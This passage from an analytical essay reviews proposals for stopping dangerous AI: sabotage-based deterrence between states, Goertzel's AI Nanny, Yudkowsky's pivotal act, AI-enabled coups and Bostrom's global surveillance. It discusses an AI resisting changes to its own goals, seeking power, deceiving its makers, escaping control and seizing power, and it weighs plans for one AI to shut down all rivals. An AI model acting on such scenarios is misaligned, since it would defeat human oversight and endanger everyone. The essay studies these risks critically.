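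Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But shutting down a country's power grid is plainly a hostile act, whereas every leading AI company does AI research every day. MIRI adds that a model better at programming in general will probably also be better at AI research, so a line drawn early enough to be safe would forbid many ordinary products. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

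Even a clear line would be useless if states had no time to respond after a rival crossed it. MIRI considers it plausible that an intelligence recursion would move too quickly for other countries to identify it and act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. Delaney points out that the threat depends on progress being neither too fast for rivals to notice in time nor so slow that the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Mazarr warns that the threat might encourage a state to hurry, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack.

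### Damage, domination and war

Sabotage might also do too little damage. Developers can restart a spoiled training run from the last saved version, or move work from a destroyed data centre to another site. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, point out that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They are probably right that sabotage would hurt. But if losing most of the world's AI hardware would delay AI by only months, as the growth rates of compute and algorithms suggest, damage to one country's data centres is unlikely to delay it longer.

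A different criticism is that *L* is smaller than MAIM assumes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. To disarm one, it would have to destroy or block almost every weapon at the first attempt, without testing the plan in real conditions. The defender could make this harder by using decoys, moving its weapons and keeping its control systems off any network. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would harm China or the United States but would not threaten its survival.

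His argument does not apply to the danger from a system that escapes its makers' control. But it does imply that nuclear weapons weaken the case for sabotage in two ways, by limiting what a state can lose if it falls behind and by making a war over sabotage much more dangerous.

Wildeford and Delaney think this danger could deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same threat as proof that vague warnings work. If it deters other countries from attacking the American power grid, it should also make them cautious about attacking American data centres.

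Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, and that people will come to accept sabotage as self-defence, as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but it would also have to change in the country under attack, where training an AI model is currently normal business and a missile strike is an act of war.

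### Whether the threat would stop the builder

Deterrence also requires the threatened government to prefer stopping its project to risking sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a country that halts its AI project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well continue. If a project costs 1 and success is worth 100, any chance of success above 1% makes it worth trying, provided that the government can lose only the money.

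To change that calculation, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. MIRI describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action unlikely to succeed, to deterrence by punishment, which leaves the country taking the action worse off even if the action succeeds. Punishment would mean attacking targets unrelated to AI and would increase the risk of war.

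Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a country's project, because the threat pushes developers away from the riskiest methods, makes them spend money on defences and shows resolve. They hope it will hold back superintelligence for "some years", until states have a more stable arrangement. Rivals that can already threaten each other's projects would have a reason to accept inspections, and an agreement to halt would be worth little unless its members could detect and stop violations.

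This makes MAIM a way to gain time for an agreement, but it would gain little unless the threat restrained both sides. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was only about six months behind the United States. If China delayed American AI by six months and continued its own work, it might build superintelligence at nearly the same date the United States would have. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself, which would make it easier for the United States to agree. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where inspectors can count them.

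### What past attacks achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor in Iraq that French companies had nearly finished building. Iraq never rebuilt it. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. The programme had to use a slower and more difficult method, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Only Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, and the inspections that followed, ended the programme.

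Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. MIRI notes that the worm probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials estimated it had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Some outside experts thought the effect was much smaller, since Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept enriching uranium.

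Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program by up to two years, while a leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months. Both countries were at war with Iran again by early 2026. The clearest success of this kind of attack is probably Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but the country had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later.

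Most of these delays lasted between a few months and a few years, and the attack on Osirak made Iraq more determined. A delay of that length might matter more in AI, where the leaders are only months apart. But the United States and China have far more money and expertise than Iraq or Syria had, and could rebuild much faster.

None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, either. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have described how American officials considered destroying China's nuclear facilities before its first test in October 1964. The officials decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear bomb, as it could now.

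### State behaviour in 2026

No American or Chinese attack meant to slow the other's AI is publicly known, even though OpenAI publishes figures on how much of its own research it has automated. Secret sabotage is possible, and a successful operation might look like an ordinary technical fault. But Mazarr finds little sign that either government expects a sudden defeat. American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

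China may be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could copy American advances and hope to make better use of them, in which case it would want to steal American research rather than disrupt it. Russia has less to lose from disruption because it has little prospect of competing. A state that was already ahead might also attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider wars to secure the advantages of advanced AI as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

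Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf show that a country already at war will treat AI infrastructure as a target. That war had other causes, so the strikes are weak evidence for MAIM, but they do suggest that sabotage would be most likely during an existing war. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on a data centre would add much less to the risk of war than in peacetime, so *w* would be small.

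American strategists disagree about whether to attack rival AI projects. At least one policy analyst has argued that the United States should consider bombing Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to artificial general intelligence first. Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, instead wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect those projects in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise recommend making AI projects more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and say they are not trying to restrict the pace of progress. If governments take this advice, a war over AI will become less likely, but the fear of sabotage will no longer do much to slow AI development.

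RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 game-theoretic study, supports the view that threats of attack could backfire. Adding the possibility of pre-emptive strikes to the model gave the players more reason to race and made the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appeared when the model included dangers such as misuse and misalignment, where an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

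## Using the first advanced AI to block all others

Sabotage is dangerous partly because the target can retaliate. A developer whose AI was far ahead of its rivals' might not face that problem, and could perhaps stop all rival projects permanently. Turchin and colleagues call such plans "One AI" solutions, because the first powerful AI prevents the development of any others. The AI, or whoever controlled it, would be a singleton.

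This strategy is attractive because only one AI would have to be safe. Most safety researchers try to make a particular system behave well, which doesn't protect against a dangerous system built elsewhere. A safe AI that could block all others would also remove that danger.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel doubted that governments could enforce relinquishment, and in 2011 he proposed that a machine do it instead. He compared this "AI Nanny" to a human nanny, who looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. It would delay the Singularity for up to 200 years, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary, while people worked out how to bring about a good one. He didn't much like the idea, because he hated bosses and wanted the Singularity as soon as possible. He aimed to get people thinking about a Nanny and its alternatives, rather than to start building one.

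The Nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a huge number of robots. Goertzel called it mildly superhuman, meaning that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would fall short of Chalmers's standard for superintelligence, which is to be as far above humans as humans are above mice.

Goertzel would give the Nanny seven goals. It should strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It should help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods such as food and housing, and it should prevent any technology that threatens its ability to do its job. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its instructions. It must hand over control of the world to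 a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

His argument for trying to build it has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential progress of technology.
2. As technology improves, people can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably start a good Singularity.
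5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel considers the first four premises likely but uncertain, and the fifth a value judgement. Even if all five are true, they don't show that the Nanny would arrive before a dangerous AI, because the fourth compares the Nanny only with a good Singularity. A developer who ignored the seven goals would have less work to do and might well finish first. The plan therefore needs a large lead, or a measure that slows other developers until the Nanny is ready.

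Goertzel returned to the idea in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper. He presents the Nanny as a plausible example of a motivational defeater, because people would deliberately choose to prevent or postpone the Singularity. Chalmers counts the article among three commentaries that deal mainly with how best to handle a singularity. In *Introduction* (2012), an overview of the journal issue, Awret says Goertzel thinks AI needs both internal constraints on its values and external constraints on what it can do.

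The 2012 article allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise of 2011. Even the temporary version might last indefinitely, because Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries if the problems remain unsolved after 200 years. The handover goal, as he words it, requires only that the successor be more intelligent, so a Nanny that followed it literally could hand control of the world to an AI that nobody had shown to be safe.

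### Goertzel's replies to objections

Goertzel answers many objections, including that a Nanny would need a world government. He replies, "yes it would … sort of." Either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate much more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders understand the risks.

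Goertzel sees no reason why the Nanny would turn into a selfish dictator. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" is about human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that good goals will go bad, but such a machine would also keep mistaken goals, and Goertzel admits that nobody could specify the goals precisely. As a safeguard, he would instruct the Nanny to listen to people who think it has misunderstood, though he concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction as well.

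The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that the argument is mainly evolutionary, and so applies to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength. This reading is questionable, because Omohundro mainly argued that resources and self-preservation help with nearly any goal, whether or not the AI has competitors. In any case, Goertzel's design gives the Nanny enormous power from the start and tells it to prevent anything that threatens its work.

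The Nanny would have to recognise a new technology more intelligent than itself in time to stop it. To explain how it could, Goertzel asks readers to imagine a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison makes the supervision seem easy, but it also suggests how little people could do about a Nanny that went wrong. Goertzel writes only "Oops" in response to the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw just after the launch.

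The length of the Nanny's term makes this more serious. If it had a 0.1% chance each year of going irreparably wrong, the chance of that happening within 200 years would be 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. At 1% a year it would be about 87%. Keeping the total below 5% would require an annual risk of less than about 1 in 3,900. Engineers have never made anything this complicated so reliable for so long. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume a constant annual risk, and a real Nanny might be most dangerous in its first years.

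Goertzel accepts that the Nanny, like government, is "odious", and asks whether anyone can offer a less odious alternative that is at least moderately realistic. The answer depends on how bad the alternatives are and whether a safe Nanny is much easier to build than a safe superintelligence.

### Is a safe Nanny easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who both worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubted the fourth premise. As Turchin and colleagues summarise their objection, making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. If they are right, developers who could build a safe Nanny would be nearly able to build a safe superintelligence, and would have much less reason to settle for 200 years of supervision.

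Goertzel had heard a more extreme version of the objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than an AI that stays friendly while it improves itself. He found this wholly implausible, because keeping goals stable through radical self-modification raises deep problems that a Nanny would avoid. A Nanny would indeed avoid them, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection holds even if a Nanny is easier to build, as long as the two systems share most of the difficulty. Designers of either system would have to turn vague human wishes into goals and make sure the system had adopted them and wasn't just pretending, all before it became too powerful to correct.

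Goertzel thought that much depends on the type of AI. He expected little trouble with systems that contain an explicit set of goals, such as OpenCog, a project he was leading. He thought the problem might be more serious with an AI that copied the structure of the brain, if its designers poorly understood how it worked. Today's leading AI systems are closer to this second case, though they don't copy the brain. They are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. Companies can train them to follow written principles, but nobody can write a goal directly into a network or reliably check that the network has adopted it. The fourth premise is therefore weaker now than it was in 2011.

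A less intelligent Nanny might be easier to control. Turchin and colleagues describe four levels:

- a surveillance system with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI;
- an AI built by a large international project, which relies on a vast store of knowledge rather than on flexible reasoning;
- an "AI police" made up of many narrow AIs that watch for dangerous systems;
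- the highly intelligent Nanny that Goertzel described.

For the second level, they also consider a human mind running on fast computers as an "AI king", though they expect this to be controversial. They hope for a system strong enough to control other people's research but weak enough for its makers to control. The first level would avoid most of Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection, but it would amount to a human government with better surveillance, and that government would have to exist first.

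### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks there is no comfortable middle level. In the 2000s MIRI planned to build the first friendly superintelligence, but by 2022 Yudkowsky had become very pessimistic about anyone's chances of doing so. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that the first developers of a controllable AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. This would be a single large task whose effects would have to last, rather than centuries of government by a Nanny.

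The argument for blocking other AIs starts with competition between developers. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of the leading developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back, they would only gain time, because better hardware and algorithms would eventually give weaker groups the same ability. Building a weak and harmless AI doesn't help either. He remarks that a sponge is very safe, but that building one would not stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

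Even if the first advanced AI is perfectly safe, later ones might not be. If five more projects reach the same level and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With 20 projects, it is about 88%.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this. It would require an AI to act all over the world in a very complicated environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He picked the example as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would need. He also uses it because he believes every real candidate is politically unacceptable, and if anyone objects to this one, he can truthfully answer that he isn't proposing it.

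Yudkowsky also uses the placeholder to test safety research, asking whether a proposed method could control a system able to shut down all the world's AI chips. He thinks many clever proposals fail, either because the resulting system would be too weak for the task or because the method would stop working on a system that strong. He concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because anything able to stop every other AI project must be able to do things its makers could not, so it cannot be safe by being weak. He compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its designers' precautions keep working.

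If this is correct, it undermines the hope for a modest Nanny. But it is a judgement about the present world, in which other developers don't want anyone to stop them. An AI that only helped governments detect violations of a ban they had already agreed to could be much weaker.

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is the near-certain death of everyone. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% should find that gamble appalling. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, since the developers most willing to attempt a pivotal act will tend to be those most pessimistic about what happens without one.

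### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a company that spends years preparing to shut down every other AI project by force. It would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the company grew, its staff would come to distrust one another, because new recruits would not all share the original outlook. Once it had a powerful AI, the company would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, which would make rash decisions more likely.

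The effect on rivals could be worse. They would learn of the plan, for instance from people who changed jobs, and would fear for their property and even their physical safety. Each would have more reason to build advanced AI first and less time to be careful. Critch adds that using an AI for such a large intervention would be frightening in itself, since the AI might be deceiving its makers.

Critch accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one will probably build an unsafe system. But he rejects the conclusion that the first developer must therefore stop the others itself. He argues that long before a company has such an AI, it will probably develop surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He agrees that humanity should be able to shut down an AI that has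 escaped control, but he doesn't want AI developers to be the ones planning to do it.

Critics of the essay replied that the disagreement reflects a difference in optimism more than a fallacy. People who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations are not worried about AI. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade it to act. Many would probably admit that a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but they think regulation is even less likely to.

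Two months later, Critch (2022) argued in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many institutions could together achieve what Yudkowsky wanted from a single act. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could shut down rogue AI. Several states and companies could each build part of it. Critch granted that coordinating them would be very difficult, but thought gradual change would alarm people less than one laboratory's plan to change the whole world.

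Yudkowsky responded by asking who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to a country that refused. He said he had chosen a frank example so that people could see how frightening such plans are, whereas a vague plan only sounds less frightening. The challenge is fair, because a network that can shut down computers anywhere gives great power to whoever controls it, however many organisations built it. But Critch is still right on his main point, that a system many governments had agreed to would give each of them less reason to race or attack than a secret plan by one company.

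Critch's hope for neutral outsiders looks harder to fulfil now that governments compete over AI. Officials who see a startling demonstration may decide to regulate the technology, or that their country must have it first. A developer that renounced pivotal acts might also fail to reassure its rivals, because they would know that its AI could still be used against them.

### How one AI would gain its position

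Turchin and colleagues point out that Goertzel does not say how the Nanny would gain power over the whole world, and the pivotal act leaves out the same step. Most countries might agree and then force the rest to comply. A united world government might have to come first, which they consider unlikely under present conditions, unless a country gained an overwhelming military advantage or a spectacular AI accident persuaded states to give up some of their sovereignty. They also warn that the opportunity for a single international AI project may have passed, since many large companies already have their own.

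One argument for a concentrated effort is that the first project may be the most careful. Turchin and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Later nuclear programmes were less cautious, and the Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops. These are only a few cases, however. A project several years ahead could also use part of its lead for safety work, but a lead of a few months would leave much less time.

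If one country's AI tried to prevent another country from developing its own, that could count as an act of war under international law. Turchin and colleagues warn that other states might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike to prevent such an AI from being built, and that even the intention to build it could draw the attention of secret services. They compare the AI to the "doomsday machine" imagined by the strategist Herman Kahn, a weapon able to kill everyone, whose construction could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. If rival AIs were already advanced, they might resist, and humanity could die in the war between the AIs.

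This is essentially Critch's argument on the scale of states, and it fits the logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A pivotal act would look to its targets like a bid for domination, whatever its motives, so a plan for lasting safety could cause the war it was meant to prevent.

A dominant AI might not have to block its rivals. Turchin and colleagues also describe a "reactive" AI, an idea they take from the researcher Daniel Dewey, which would let other people build their own systems but limit the damage those systems could do. Whether this could work depends on how much easier attack is than defence. Prevention would be the only protection if one rogue AI could kill everyone before a stronger and friendlier one could respond. If defence could keep up, nobody would need to shut down every other project, which would greatly weaken the case for a pivotal act.

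### Who would hold the power

If the technical problems are solved and the AI does exactly what its operators want, they would be able to stop every other AI project, and could probably do much else. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, studied how quickly AI might advance before turning to the danger that people will use it to stage a coup (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

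People who want to take power today need help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors are especially worried about systems that are loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and only a few people having access to the most capable AI. The leader could be the head of a government or of an AI company. They recommend, among other measures, training AI to refuse to assist a coup, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems.

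A pivotal act would require almost the opposite of that last recommendation, because one group must have a capability that everyone else lacks and be able to use it before anyone can object. The Nanny has a similar weakness. Its makers might secretly program it to obey only them. Goertzel replies that they would have good reason not to, since others who suspected this would probably capture and torture them for the password. That threat would hardly deter people who already controlled a machine with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. His other suggestion, an open international project, is better, though the Nanny would take longer to build.

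A commenter on the coup report points out that a successful human coup would at least be evidence that people could control AI, since the AI would have given power to the person who asked for it. But the commenter thinks an attempted coup would probably make it very easy for an AI with its own goals to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their AI to take control for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. The same is true of a pivotal act, where the operators would be in a hurry and would have told as few people as possible.

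These risks can be combined in a rough comparison. Let *a* be the chance that the first AI is safe in ordinary use, and *r* the chance that the world then survives all the later projects if nobody stops them. Let *b* be the chance that the first AI stays safe when its operators use it to block everyone else, and *g* the chance that they do not abuse this power or keep it permanently. If a permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, and war over the plan is left out, the pivotal act improves the odds only if

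*b* × *g* > *a* × *r*, or equivalently *g* > *ar* / *b*.

If five later projects each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does, *r*, is about 59%. If *a* is 80% and the more demanding task reduces *b* to 60%, then *g*, the chance that the operators use the power well and give it up, would need to be at least 79%. If each later project has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, *r* rises to about 90% and the required value of *g* is more than 100%, so the act would make things worse even if the operators were certain to use the power well and give it up.

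## World government and universal surveillance

A world government could block dangerous AI projects with far more consent than a company acting alone, though it would have at least as much power. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the best-known argument for taking the idea seriously, which covers every kind of technology and includes a race to build superintelligence as one example.

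### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing a black one through luck rather than good policy.

Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to illustrate what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government that understood the danger could close its physics departments, but the banned students would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, governments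 would lose a few cities, then confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, house raids and summary executions. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early form of the worry to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech about the atomic bomb in the House of Lords.

Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

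"Devastation" means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology threatens extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

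He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out |
| 2b | Many people gain from small harmful acts that add up to a disaster | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
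| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even cooperative people overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence as type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. It would also be type 1 if better algorithms let small groups build such a system on ordinary computers. A race between governments can't be stopped without control over them, but stopping small groups might require watching everyone.

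### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

Bostrom counts a permanent halt to technological development as an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours giving up only particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and developing protective technologies first. But inventing things in a safer order mostly delays the problem, and doesn't solve it if the defence is always much harder to build than the weapon.

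Changing people's motives fails against type 1 dangers because even a tiny number who remain willing to cause destruction may be enough. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many willing destroyers a future technology would require, and that the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving a number moves it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), so if the uncertainty covers three to six orders, halving removes between 0.3/6 and 0.3/3 of the risk, or 5 to 10%. Persuasion is more promising when the danger comes from a few governments. Even the ability to strike first safely would be less alarming between countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden.

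That leaves policing to control individuals and governance to control states, and some dangers require both. A state that perfectly controls its citizens can still start a war, and judging by history, stronger control at home may make wars bloodier. A world agreement against engineered plagues would also fail if one member refused to monitor its laboratories. Bostrom compares such a country, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

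The governing body would need the power to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation if left unresolved, but it would not have to run schools or set taxes. Bostrom adds that, for this argument, a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. Either arrangement would be close to a singleton.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" to show what highly effective policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other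 sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For today's 8.3 billion people, that would be about $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many crimes. But the $140 is a price at which the scheme would be affordable, and he does not derive it from the cost of cameras, computing and staff.

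Reliability could be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, which would be at least 8,300 people. If they all attempted an attack and the system stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would still succeed. Civilisation could survive the loss of eight cities, but if a single attack could kill billions, the system would have to miss fewer than about one attempt in 80,000 to keep the chance of any success below 10%. Even if it raised false alarms about only 0.1% of people, it would wrongly flag 8.3 million, or 1,000 innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after several great cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

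Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, rather than waiting for a specific danger to appear, because the warning might last only hours or days and the system would take years to build. International cooperation can take even longer. The nuclear powers have achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort, although everyone accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, as a success.

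He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone could later use the system to impose totalitarian rule. He suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve the system's operation. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

Bostrom analyses the panopticon without recommending it, though critics sometimes describe it as his proposal. He says almost nothing about its drawbacks because he thinks they are well known, and he does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He concludes that the hypothesis adds a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He suggests starting with narrow measures, such as closer supervision of biological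 laboratories.

### Caplan on how tyrannies end

The economist Bryan Caplan had already made many of the arguments against a world state in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, police terror, and control of the economy and communications. Such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or a matter of luck.

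Nazi Germany ended only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but their successors were less committed to totalitarianism. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and decades later Gorbachev's modest reforms ran out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping moved the country towards a market economy.

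Caplan rejects the common view that these systems collapsed because they didn't work. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good. The leaders changed course because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with those countries, but then it would stop learning from them and eventually fall dangerously far behind.

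A totalitarian world state would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare it with, and it could stagnate without any rival overtaking it. Stagnation would even help the regime, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten it. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

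This reading is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. North Korea suggests that the outside world is a weaker check than he thinks. Power there has passed from father to son twice, and the regime has remained extremely repressive despite bordering a much richer South Korea, though Chinese support has helped it survive.

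### What AI surveillance would change

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater threat to the regime was secret sceptics inside the party, whom cameras would do little to expose. He worries more about technologies that could read minds, breed obedient citizens or keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

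AI blurs this distinction. A system that had analyzed an official's every message and facial expression in meetings might identify private doubts much better than a human informer could. But it could not reliably predict a future change of mind. Caplan says Gorbachev's full intentions are unclear even now.

If leaders rule for an average of 20 years, a regime that lasts 1,000 years must survive 50 changes of leader. For even a 50% chance of surviving them all, each succession would have to go right about 98.6% of the time. Screening every candidate with AI might make succession that reliable, although the Soviet and Chinese regimes both became milder after the first dictator to rule by mass terror died.

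Replacing soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems, as in an AI-enabled coup, would be a bigger change. A dictator could give those systems permanent instructions, so that the police would not obey a successor who tried to reform the regime. The regime would then not need loyal successors, but it would depend on the AI keeping its instructions for centuries, without anyone being able to change them.

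AI might also weaken the other half of Caplan's argument. A closed country that used AI to do its own research could keep up with its neighbours without exposing its elite to foreign ideas. Totalitarianism could then last without a world government, though a country far behind in AI could still lose a war.

Stable totalitarianism would be hard to achieve. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. AI surveillance helps most with internal resistance, which, according to Caplan, earlier totalitarian regimes were already good at suppressing.

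### Fear as a route to world government

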